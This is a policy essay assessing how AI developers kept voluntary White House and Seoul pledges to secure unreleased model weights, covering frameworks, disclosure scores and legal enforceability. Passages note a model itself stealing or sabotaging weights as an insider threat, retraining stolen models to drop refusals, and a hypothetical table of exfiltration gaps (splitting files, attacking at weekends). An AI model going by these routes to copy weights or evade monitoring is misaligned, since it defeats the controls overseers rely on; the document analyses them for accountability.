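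Ten of the twelve companies had a framework by the deadline, but xAI had only a draft. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the company then missed its own date of 10 May 2025 for a final version. In July, the *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) still called the document a draft, but by December METR was listing it without that label. Nvidia had joined the pledge only three days before the deadline. METR lists Nvidia's framework after xAI's, in what looks like order of publication, so Nvidia may have been slightly late.

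As of December 2025, according to METR, six signatories had published no framework: 01.ai, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but did not include a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a framework for "on-device" AI, meaning models that run on a phone or another product. Such models are unlikely to be at the frontier, and the company distributes their weights on the devices it sells.

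In March 2025 METR (2025) described the IBM and Samsung papers as "similar documents" that the companies published in response to Seoul. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is stricter and counts all eight companies, including all three Chinese signatories, as having failed to honour the commitment. Its count is closer to the text of the commitment, which calls for a framework "focused on severe risks".

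Magic wrote a safety framework before it needed one. The security measures in its policy start only "if and when" its models prove proficient at dangerous tasks, such as discovering new software vulnerabilities. A company that published nothing could argue that it had no frontier model and therefore nothing to demonstrate, but Magic could have made the same argument and still published its policy.

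Publishing a framework did not necessarily fulfil the pledge. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original sixteen signatories had fallen short on at least one part of the pledge. It named Meta and xAI, which had published something, and Mistral, which had not. Companies also differed in how fully they had put their frameworks into practice. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute described some frameworks as substantially implemented, relying partly on the companies' own accounts, but could not tell how fully others had been implemented (*Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2025).

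### How the frameworks dealt with weights

METR found a passage on the security of model weights in 11 of the 12 frameworks. The table classifies these passages and lists the attackers mentioned in the extracts METR quoted in December 2025. A company may mention other attackers elsewhere in its framework.

| Company | First framework | Security for weights | Attackers in the quoted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
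| Anthropic | 2023 | Rises with capability | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, some state programmes |
| OpenAI | 2023 | Rises with capability | None |
| Google | 2024 | Rises with capability | None listed, but the levels follow RAND's |
| Magic | 2024 | Rises with capability | Non-state actors, "and eventually state-level actors" |
| Naver | 2024 | No passage | None |
| Meta | 2025 | Rises with capability | None |
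| G42 | 2025 | Rises with capability | State-sponsored groups, organised crime, terrorists |
| Cohere | 2025 | General promise | Insiders |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Rises with capability | Most cybercrime groups, insiders |
| Amazon | 2025 | Rises with capability | An unspecified "malicious actor" |
| xAI | 2025 | General promise | A "motivated non-state actor" |
| Nvidia | 2025 | Rises in a single step | None |

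**Security that rises with capability.** This form follows paragraph III most closely, because the company links each level of danger to a level of protection. Under its February 2025 framework, for example, Microsoft rates a model as low, medium, high or critical risk on each of several dangerous abilities. A model is high risk if, for instance, it would give someone with a science education meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Microsoft promised to protect the weights of high-risk models with "security measures protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats".

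Microsoft therefore named its attackers, including the insiders that paragraph III leaves out. It also said the level involves encrypted weights, a short list of teams with access to the most capable models, and testers who imitate thieves. It was much less definite about critical-risk models. It suggested tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave, but wrote that security practices needed further work. METR's extract on this top level doesn't specify an attacker.

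G42 set four security levels, but their descriptions do little to distinguish the attackers it expects to stop. At the second level, it would already be "highly unlikely" that a state-sponsored group could obtain the weights. The third and fourth both cover determined attempts with state support, in nearly the same words, and only the third mentions algorithmic secrets. This makes it hard to tell what G42 would add at the fourth level.

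Meta restricted access more tightly as risk increased, from a core research team to a small number of experts. At the highest risk level, it promised to prevent theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Under that wording, and because Meta didn't name the attackers it would defend against, it can decide for itself how much protection is worth paying for.

In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) made a general promise of good security that applies to every model, however dangerous. It stated that its security standards were sufficient to prevent important model information from "being stolen by a motivated non-state actor", and listed encryption of the weights, access based on an employee's role, and monitoring for unauthorised transfers.

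xAI does have thresholds, but they measure how a model behaves. Before deployment, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These figures are of little help in deciding how well to guard the weights, because a thief could retrain a stolen model to stop refusing. xAI's framework therefore lacks the connection between security and thresholds that paragraph III describes.

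Even so, xAI named an attacker more plainly than several companies with elaborate scales. The term "non-state actor" also suggests that xAI wasn't claiming to be safe from governments.

Naver's 2024 framework is the only one of the twelve in which METR found nothing on the security of model weights, and it doesn't name an attacker who might steal them. METR summarises the framework's subject matter as "Loss of Control, Misuse (e.g., biochemical weaponization)".

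Naver's framework probably falls short of paragraph III, under which a company should cover "safety and security-related" measures of some kind, though not necessarily controls on weights. The framework includes deployment safeguards and conditions for halting a deployment, but neither would help if someone stole the weights.

### Security passages that later changed

Anthropic has weakened its security commitments since the Paris summit, but only those for future models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 14 May 2025 contained the list of attackers in the table. The list applied to a standard called ASL-3, for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also planned a stronger standard for more capable models, equivalent to RAND's fourth security level, which is meant to prevent theft by states.

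In February 2026 Anthropic moved that stronger standard into a list of "industry-wide recommendations". Williams and Freund concluded that this change had "weakened future security commitments", although the ASL-3 protections stayed in place. Anthropic had decided that it couldn't take on the burden of some safeguards alone. In its view, a developer that stopped to build them could fall behind less careful rivals, and the world might be no safer.

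The July 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets the company's plans and its recommendations side by side, so the gap is easy to see:

| If a model could... | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly in line with RAND's fourth level |
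| Do or greatly speed up the work of large research teams | Complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers | Security roughly in line with RAND's fourth level, against teams that may have the backing of "top-tier states" |

Anthropic puts the most capable attackers it names in the column that it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It will also adopt some stronger measures if it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

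The Seoul text permits changes of approach, and Anthropic published detailed reasons for its change. The change is harder to reconcile with Paragraph IV, in which companies promise not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep the risk below their thresholds. Anthropic removed the wording that implied it would pause in that situation. It could reply that Seoul lets a company base its thresholds on "other relevant risk factors", and that the behaviour of rivals is one of them. Under that reading, Anthropic would still be keeping the pledge, but the pledge would be much weaker. The old policy was also less firm than it looked, because a footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

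Google, by contrast, raised its recommended security level in April 2026. Its previous framework recommended RAND's second security level for models that could help people cause severe harm with weapons or cyberattacks. The new edition recommends "Security Level 2+" for them, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, the additions include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response.

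Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to accept a lower level of security than the one it recommends if it judges that level adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If Google recommends level 2+ for a new model but two competitors protect equally capable models at level 2, Google could treat level 2 as enough. Google can also waive the recommended level if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

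OpenAI may be the next company to change its framework. The 2025 version required additional security for any model at the highest risk level, "Critical", and OpenAI expected to revise the framework before a model reached that level. In August 2026 it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### What Seoul caused

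Anthropic and OpenAI published the first versions of their safety frameworks in 2023, the year before the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind's is dated 17 May 2024 in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), four days before the companies made the pledge. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, nevertheless describes them all as following the summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from the three earlier frameworks. The pledge therefore mostly described what these three companies were already doing.

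Magic's policy isn't direct evidence of the Seoul pledge's effect either, because the company published the policy in 2024 and signed the pledge only in February 2025.

The argument that the Seoul pledge led companies to write frameworks rests on the other eight, none of which had one before the summit: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. A November update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that companies had announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, and several appeared within days of the deadline. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) records that Google DeepMind issued its second version on 4 February, which suggests that the deadline mattered even to companies that already had a framework.

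Some of the eight might eventually have published a framework without the pledge. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had already written safety policies for the British government in October 2023, with sections on weight security. But those policies were lists of practices and didn't tie security to thresholds the way Microsoft's framework later did. The timing is also hard to explain without Seoul, particularly for companies like G42, which hadn't signed the 2023 White House commitments. The pledge probably led several companies to write a framework and others to write theirs sooner.

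The Seoul pledge's effect on later editions of the frameworks is harder to identify, because developers now have legal reasons to publish them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the security of "unreleased model weights" against "internal or external parties". xAI's December 2025 edition states that it complies with this law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union.

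There is less evidence that the Seoul pledge led companies to name an attacker. Of the eight companies that had no framework before the summit, G42, Microsoft and xAI named a particular kind of outside attacker in the passages METR quoted. Cohere named insiders, and the other four named no specific attacker. If the companies had understood paragraph III to require a named attacker, their frameworks should have been more consistent on this point.

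Frameworks that owed little to the Seoul pledge also described attackers. In its first comparison, in August 2024, METR found that every policy it studied committed the developer to protecting weights from "increasingly sophisticated adversaries". The pledge gave companies a reason to write about security, but not the terms to specify an attacker. Those more likely came from RAND's report on weight security, published in the same month as the pledge. Magic based its security measures on RAND's recommendations, and Google uses RAND's security levels.

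## Whether companies reported on their security

A safety framework describes what a company plans to do, so the public needs a later report to learn whether the company did it. The White House signatories never promised to report on how they protected model weights, and the Seoul signatories promised a report with broad exceptions. Anyone checking Commitment 3 therefore had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose. MIT Technology Review checked it in July 2024 and graded the companies "Good". Wang and colleagues reviewed documents published through the end of that year and found that the companies did worse on Commitment 3 than on any of the other seven.

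### What the White House signatories had to publish

The White House text covers reporting in Commitment 6, and Commitment 3 doesn't mention it. Under Commitment 6, companies publish a report on each significant new in-scope model they release to the public. The report covers the model's abilities and limitations, its suitable and unsuitable uses, and its effects on society, such as bias. It also includes safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The list does not include how the company stores the weights or who can copy them.

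The timing of the reports also doesn't suit Commitment 3, because companies have to report only when they release a model to the public. If a company builds a powerful model and uses it only internally, the weights are unreleased by any definition and Commitment 3 covers them, but the company doesn't have to publish anything about the model.

The best argument for a wider reporting duty is a sentence in the July fact sheet. According to the copy in AGORA, the Commitment 6 report "will cover both security risks and societal risks". The White House's fact sheet for the next group of signatories, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), has almost the same sentence. "Security risks" probably means dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, because both fact sheets also use "security testing" for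 the checks companies make for those dangers before release. In ordinary English, though, the theft of a model is a security risk too. The fact sheets are also only summaries, and the full text of Commitment 6 has no such phrase.

Under Commitment 1, companies promised to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in the same reports. Red-teaming means adversarial testing. The promise doesn't seem to cover security, because it comes at the end of a passage about testing and the White House put model weights under a separate heading, "Security". A company could still call its insider-threat programme a safety procedure.

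The introduction to the July text also separates safety from security. The companies' duty on safety includes "making the results of those assessments public". Their duty on security is to safeguard their models and share best practices and standards, but it doesn't mention the public, so companies can share best practices privately, for example through an industry forum. The eight September signatories had slightly more room to withhold information even in private, because the White House added that they would share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations".

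Wang and colleagues also concluded that, apart from Commitment 6, the text did not commit companies to publishing information about what they had done. A company that did not report how it protected its model weights was therefore not breaking a commitment.

### What Seoul added

In paragraph VII of the text in AGORA, the Seoul signatories promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of paragraphs I to VI, which include the controls on unreleased weights in paragraph III.

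Publishing a framework doesn't fully satisfy the commitment to report on implementation. Suppose a company's framework limits access to its most dangerous model to 50 people. Publishing the framework discloses the limit, but the company would also have to report whether it kept to that limit. The Future of Life Institute encountered this gap when it reviewed the frameworks in November 2025.

A company can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to an extent "disproportionate to the societal benefit". It isn't clear whether this proportionality test applies to both exceptions. If it applies only to commercial information, a company can withhold any detail that would help a thief even slightly, however useful that detail would be to the public. If it also applies to risk, the company has to weigh the added risk against the public benefit.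 On either reading, a company can withhold only the information that would do harm, because companies committed to transparency "except insofar as" it would do so. For example, a company that can't safely publish its alarm settings can usually still disclose that it has alarms.

Governments may know far more than the public does, because companies should share the details they don't publish with them "as appropriate". But the text doesn't require governments to disclose what they receive, so outsiders can't tell whether companies are sharing these details.

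When Wang and colleagues assessed White House Commitment 2, on sharing information, they credited only Anthropic and OpenAI with giving the government information that wasn't public. Both companies had agreements giving model access to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models before and after release. Those agreements are not evidence that anyone from the government inspected how the companies guarded the weights.

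Under paragraph VIII, companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and whether the companies follow those frameworks. A company could meet this commitment by stating that no outsider checks its security. That answer would still be useful, because readers would know they were relying on the company's own account.

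### What reviewers found after one year

On 22 July 2024, a year and a day after the White House announcement, MIT Technology Review published *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (Heikkilä, 2024). Heikkilä had asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection replied, and outside researchers commented on the results. Commitment 3 received the grade "Good". According to Wang and colleagues, the article found clear progress on technical measures, such as red-teaming and watermarking, and on safety research, but less progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting.

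Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published at the same anniversary, was more critical. It did not examine weight security, but it described two problems that also affect Commitment 3.

Vague promises are easy to keep. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies for the website AI Lab Watch, thought that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid people who reported flaws, but excluded important kinds, such as ways to get round a model's safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought that even such a scheme "arguably complies". It would be similarly hard to judge whether an insider-threat programme with one part-time analyst complied, because companies promised a "robust" programme without saying what that meant.

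Outsiders also can't see what companies do. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that companies which claimed to have tested their models thoroughly had not revealed the results or exactly what they were testing for. Companies had promised to publish their test results but had made no similar promise about securing model weights, so there was even less reason to expect detail there.

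### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

The most detailed assessment so far is by Wang and colleagues. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, and took the wording of each from the White House text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, making 480 decisions in total. A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met.

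The researchers first collected each company's main documents, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety policies. They then used an AI search engine to look for anything they had missed, and read the pages it returned. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company's score depended only on what it chose to publish. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

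Two researchers scored every indicator separately, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the other 117. Companies received a point in about 53% of the final scores, and two people assigning points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, which is plausible because the text uses words like "robust" and "appropriately".

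Commitment 3 has three indicators, one for each measure in its paragraph:

- **Secure environment.** The company has security controls that protect the weights in particular. General cloud security or cybersecurity isn't enough.
- **Insider threats.** The company has a programme to detect insider threats "in relation to their models or AI services".
- **Access.** The company lets only staff who need the weights for their jobs have access to them. Limits on access to data or code don't count.

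A company with excellent security could therefore score zero, either because it published nothing or because it described its security without mentioning models. Wang and colleagues say that a zero means only that their search did not find enough evidence.

### Results for model weights

| Company | Secure environment | Insider threats | Access | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
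| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default | 3 |
| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | No | No | 0 |

Excluding Palantir, five companies earned a total of eight points. All five signed in July 2023 and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Meta is the only forum member with no points.

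Companies did worst on insider threat programmes. Only Anthropic had published evidence of one, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, even though the White House text is most specific about this measure and insiders are the only kind of attacker it names.

IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all sell products or services that help customers detect insider threats. None of them clearly stated that it used such tools to protect its own AI models, so all three scored zero on the insider-threat indicator. They may well use these tools themselves, and one sentence saying so might have earned each company a point.

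Inflection's score of zero shows how much the scores depend on what a company has published. Wang and colleagues found that Inflection restricted access to data and code, but found nothing about weights. In January 2025, within weeks of their cut-off date, Inflection told the Brennan Center, when asked, how it protected its weights. Its security had probably not changed much in those weeks.

### Why the average is both 17% and 23%

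Wang and colleagues give 17% as the average score for weight security in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir.

The 16 companies were each scored on three indicators, for a maximum of 48 points. They earned eight points (16.7%) through disclosure. Palantir's three default points bring the total to 11 (22.9%).

Wang and colleagues gave Palantir those points because, to their knowledge, it did not develop frontier models. Their table of scores gives Palantir 100%, but they still name it among the 11 companies that scored zero and write that no company got full marks. Palantir's overall score also differs between the text, where it is 36.7% (11 of 30 indicators), and the table, where it is 47% (14 of 30). The researchers most likely changed Palantir's score late in their work and updated only some of the figures.

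Neither average represents Palantir well, because a zero suggests that it failed to disclose something and 100% suggests that it disclosed everything. If the commitment doesn't apply to Palantir, the simplest solution is to leave it out, which gives 8 points out of 45, or 17.8%. A single number should therefore be close to 17%. Commitment 3 has the lowest average whichever method is used, since the next lowest, for rewarding people who report flaws, is 34.4%.

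There is a reasonable case for some allowance, since the September text that Palantir signed recognises that companies' responsibilities depend on their role in AI development. But Palantir scored 100% for having nothing to protect, without publishing anything about weights. Meta had published an intention to detect insider threats and scored zero because it gave no evidence of having acted on it. A reader who saw only the percentages would conclude that Palantir had been the most open of the 16 companies.

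Meta's zero is also hard to interpret. Its flagship in the study was Llama 3.3, and by the end of 2024 anyone could download the weights, so Commitment 3 no longer required Meta to protect them. The relevant questions were how Meta had guarded the weights before it published them and how it was guarding its unreleased models. Wang and colleagues found nothing specific on the security of Llama's weights at any stage, so the zero is still a fair record of what Meta disclosed, but it provides little evidence about whether Meta was breaking its promise.

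### Whether the scoring was too strict

The criteria are stricter than Commitment 3 in one respect, because they require clear evidence that a company applies an insider-threat programme to its AI models. A company could meet the commitment's trade-secret standard with a single programme covering everything it owns. Google has a company-wide insider-threat team, but it got no point for the insider-threat indicator because Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that it applied such a programme to its Gemini models.

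Google was scored more generously on access. It got the point because it limits access to "necessary personnel" for business purposes, although the explanation for the score doesn't mention weights. Cohere had published a similar statement, that only employees who needed cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools for their roles could use them, but it got no point, on the grounds that access to infrastructure is "not equivalent" to access to weights. It's hard to see why the two companies should have different scores.

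Anthropic also received a point for controls it was still "implementing", while Meta received none for its intentions. That distinction is easier to defend because Anthropic had named the controls and said it had begun, but the difference between a plan and a measure in progress is small.

There are so few indicators that each of these judgements moves the average by about two percentage points. If Google lost its point for access, the average would fall from 17% to 15%. If Google kept that point and gained one for insider threats, and Cohere gained one for access, the average would rise to 21%. Commitment 3 would need nine more points to pass the next lowest commitment, so its ranking is much more reliable than any one company's score.

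### Why the two verdicts differ

Wang and colleagues thought their findings largely agreed with Heikkilä's. Much of the apparent conflict between the two assessments on model weights disappears when they are compared on the same basis.

The choice of companies explains part of the gap. Heikkilä graded the original signatories, six of which replied. Those six earned all eight points awarded in the later study, or 44% of the 18 available to them. The other ten companies, most of which were never in the magazine's survey, earned none and bring the average down to 17%. Even 44% is a low score, though, so this isn't the whole explanation.

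Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what a company had published itself, and only if it matched one of their indicators. A company answering a journalist's question can describe whatever it is proudest of, including things it has never published. If it answered "we have strengthened our access controls and launched a new cybersecurity initiative", the journalist would have good reason to think it was making an effort. But that sentence would earn no points from Wang and colleagues even if it appeared on the company's website, because it doesn't mention weights or insiders.

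The assessments also fit different parts of Commitment 3. "Good" is a fair grade for the promise in the title, to "invest" in safeguards, if several large companies can point to new spending and new security projects. The indicators come from the paragraph below the title, which is worded more firmly. A company can easily keep the promise in the title without there being any public evidence of the measures in the paragraph.

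Timing doesn't explain why the studies' verdicts differ. The later study covered five more months of publications, including the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, so if anything the companies should have looked better in it.

"Good" is therefore best understood as a judgement that the leading companies were doing something about security, and 17% as a measure of how much the signatories had publicly disclosed. Neither assessor tested a system, read an access log or interviewed a security team about an incident, so their assessments can't show whether the weights were safe.

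### Whether secrecy is a good excuse

Security teams have reason to be discreet, because publishing how a company's defences work also tells attackers what to avoid. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that "maximal transparency" about weights could undermine the weights' security. They add that some companies may not be free to publish information they have shared with governments or each other.

They reply that every indicator was met by at least one company. They take this as a sign that other companies could make a "Pareto improvement", a change that benefits someone and leaves nobody worse off. If Anthropic can reveal that it has an insider programme, and OpenAI can describe how staff request access to weights, it's hard to see why Google or Meta couldn't publish the same information.

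The reply rests on very few companies. Only Anthropic met the indicator for insider threats, and no company earned all three points. One company's disclosure doesn't prove that disclosing was safe, since the company may have made a mistake. Still, a disclosure as general as "we have an insider programme" probably adds little risk. An attacker would assume that a large AI company has one, and the reminder might put off an employee who is thinking of stealing.

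The reply is much less convincing when applied to details. The fictional company Elm, with 60 engineers and a 50-gigabyte approval rule, illustrates where it stops being convincing.

| What Elm could publish | What a thief would learn | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|
| That it has an insider programme covering weights | Almost nothing | That the programme exists, but not whether it works |
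| That 60 people can copy the weights | How many people there are to bribe or trick, but not who they are | Whether access is narrow |
| That transfers above 50 gigabytes need approval | To split the weights into smaller files | Little more than if Elm had left out the number |
| That an analyst reads the alerts on weekday mornings | To start on a Friday night | That nobody is watching at the weekend |
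| That testers failed to take the weights, or succeeded and Elm has fixed the flaw | Little, if Elm leaves out the method | Whether the defences stopped a real attempt |

Elm has good reason to keep the 50-gigabyte limit and the analyst's hours secret, although its own engineers probably know both. But this doesn't justify withholding everything, since disclosing the last row would be the most useful to the public and has little downside. None of the indicators covers that row.

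Companies can most easily disclose which security measures they have, but this is also the weakest evidence that their secrets are protected. In 2022, Google could truthfully have reported that it had such measures for its AI secrets while Linwei Ding was uploading files to his personal account unnoticed.

An outside inspector could avoid much of this problem by reviewing the access lists, alerts and test results in private and publishing only a conclusion. Paragraph VII allows this, since companies can share details with "trusted actors", and paragraph VIII would oblige them to explain the arrangement. Chris Painter of METR made a similar point about testing models when he told Transformer that the public would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". The public would still have to trust the inspector, but that is easier than trusting a company's assessment of itself.

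### Companies' own accounts of their progress

According to Wang and colleagues, half of the 16 White House signatories published something about how they were carrying out the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Wang and colleagues did not always accept these accounts. For example, Meta counted its public documents about its models as sharing information with others, but Wang and colleagues thought the promise required more than publishing.

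They also complained that many of the statements were general and came without proof. One example they quoted was "we're prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models". This is close to the title of Commitment 3, but it replaces "invest in" with "prioritizing" and leaves out insider threats and weights. It doesn't describe what the company did to meet the commitment.

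Wang and colleagues recommend Anthropic's tracking page as an example for other companies. The page lists every voluntary commitment Anthropic has made and what the company has done about each one. This is particularly useful for model weight security, because Anthropic has made overlapping promises to the White House, in Seoul and under the G7 code, and readers can see which measures Anthropic thinks will satisfy each promise. The page also makes omissions easier to spot. But Anthropic decides what counts as fulfilment, and Wang and colleagues caution that the page doesn't show that the company met their standard or the White House's.

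Companies said more about securing model weights when a government asked them to. All seven original signatories covered weight security in their October 2023 policies for the British government. The White House, which had not asked for a report on weights, never got one from every company. In *Do companies' AI Safety Policies meet government best practice?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and his colleagues compared companies' policies with the British government's recommendations that year. Like every other scoring project that Wang and colleagues surveyed, theirs had little information about what happened inside the companies.

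Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a similar request from the start. Six months after signing, companies could publish a report that states, for each commitment, what they changed because of it. On that schedule, the first seven companies would have reported in January 2024, and readers could have distinguished new safeguards from existing ones. Wang and colleagues also want governments to specify what evidence would be enough. For Commitment 3, that might be the number of people with access to the weights or the date of the last outside test.

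Since 2025, companies that follow the G7's code of conduct have had a common reporting framework that includes questions about security. The common questions let readers compare companies and make it harder for a company to answer a question about theft by discussing its customers' data, but the answers are still self-reported.

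## Whether the pledges still apply and can be enforced

The July 2023 text has no expiry date. The White House recorded that companies "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Nothing in the text ties the commitments to President Biden's time in office, so the change of administration in January 2025 did not end them. New frontier AI laws that cover substantially the same issues could end them.

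The word "intend" is weaker than "promise", so a company could presumably announce that it no longer intends to keep the commitments, without waiting for a law. If it says nothing, its 2023 statement still stands. In March 2025 Anthropic removed the White House commitments from its website. After The Midas Project noticed the removal, the company said it still stood by them.

### The argument that the White House commitments have lapsed

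A signatory that wanted to be free of Commitment 3 could argue as follows:

1. The commitments last only until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force.
2. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a regulation in this sense.
3. It covers substantially the same issues, including the security of unreleased weights.
4. It came into force on 1 January 2026, so the commitments ended that day.

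The second premise depends on what "regulations" means. American lawyers often use the word for rules that an agency issues under a statute. The sentence just before the duration clause refers to "existing laws and regulations", as if they were different, so a statute like SB 53 might not count. But according to the introduction, "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement" are expected to follow. If the commitments were meant to fill a gap until binding rules arrived, it would be odd if an agency's rule ended them but an act of Congress did not. "Regulations" therefore probably includes statutes.

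It is harder to say whether a state law counts. The introduction mentions executive action and bipartisan legislation, so the drafters evidently expected federal rules, but they didn't write "federal" in the clause. A state law can also have the same effect as a federal one, because a company can't protect a file in California and leave the same file exposed in Texas.

The same reasoning could apply to foreign laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which is officially a "Regulation". But the introduction treats work with other countries as a separate project, aimed at an international code of conduct. The AI Act also applies to models that a company places on the European market, so it may not cover a model used only internally, the clearest case of unreleased weights.

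The third premise raises the question of whether the commitments end together or separately. They cover eight subjects, from testing to cancer research, and SB 53 leaves out several of them. If a law has to cover most of the eight before any commitment ends, SB 53 probably doesn't end any of them. If each commitment ends separately, a law on weight security could end Commitment 3 and leave the promise about labelling AI-generated images in place. The second reading fits the purpose better, because under the first, a law that covered most of the subjects but not weights would end the promise to protect weights without replacing it.

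### Four possible replacements

| | On weight security | On insiders | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of October 2023 | Developers had to report how they protected weights | Nothing in the provision on weights | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers unreleased weights | Covers "internal" as well as external parties | In force since January 2026 |
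| New York's RAISE Act | As amended, much the same as SB 53 | As amended, much the same as SB 53 | Signed, but takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories set a security goal and take measures to meet it | The goal must cover insiders, and the measures include background checks | Voluntary, but supports binding duties in the AI Act |

The executive order is the weakest candidate for having ended the commitments. It required only reports, and the Commerce Department never finalised the permanent reporting rule it had proposed. The administration that wrote both the commitments and the order evidently thought the commitments were still in effect, because it announced Apple's signature nine months after the order. If the order had ended the commitments in 2023, revoking it would not obviously have revived them, since the clause describes only how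 they end.

**SB 53** is the strongest candidate. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow their own frameworks. The law doesn't require a detection programme for insiders or limit access by job function, so its standard is looser than Commitment 3's. But the duration clause refers to the same "issues", not the same standards, and SB 53 covers weight security.

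**The RAISE Act** can't have ended anything yet, because the clause requires regulations to "come into force", not just to pass.

The EU code comes closest to settling which attackers a company's security should stop, a question Commitment 3 left open. Companies that sign the code must specify these attackers, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They have to include states only if they expect states to attack. The code also treats theft or sabotage by a model itself as an insider threat. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The AI Act's duty to protect the most powerful models also binds Meta, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching it. But that duty requires only "adequate" cybersecurity, and the requirement to specify attackers is in the code, not the Act.

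A large developer therefore has a respectable argument that Commitment 3 lapsed for it in January 2026. The argument works only if a state law counts and each commitment can lapse separately. It doesn't work for a signatory that is too small for SB 53 to cover or that trains no frontier models. But the White House commitments probably still apply, because the drafters expected national rules and none have been adopted.

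Federal AI legislation may not arrive soon. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposed it at the end of September 2026 and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI.

The Seoul commitments have no duration clause, so new laws don't end them. If the White House text's Commitment 3 lapsed, the ten companies that signed both texts would keep their Seoul promises about weights but lose the explicit rules on access, insider detection and storage. The six that signed only the White House text would no longer have any promise about weights under either text.

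### Deceptive-practice law

Neither pledge contains a penalty, but a company can still face legal action for misleading the public about its security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. In 2020 the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of misleading users about how it encrypted their calls, and Zoom settled. In such cases the violation is the misleading statement, even if the company made it voluntarily.

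Much would depend on the wording in the case of the fictional company Elm, where 60 engineers can copy the weights and an analyst reviews alerts on weekday mornings.

| What Elm tells the public | What is true | Strength of a deception case |
|---|---|---|
| "Only staff who need our weights for their jobs can copy them" | 25 of the 60 engineers have moved to other work but kept their access | Fairly strong, because the access list disproves the statement |
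| "We have a robust insider threat detection programme" | Nobody looks at the alerts at weekends | Weak, because the programme exists and "robust" has no agreed test |
| Nothing since it signed in 2023 | It never set up an insider programme | Uncertain, because a broken promise isn't necessarily a false statement |

A company therefore takes on more legal risk by publishing details than by repeating the title of Commitment 3, which gives companies another reason to be vague.

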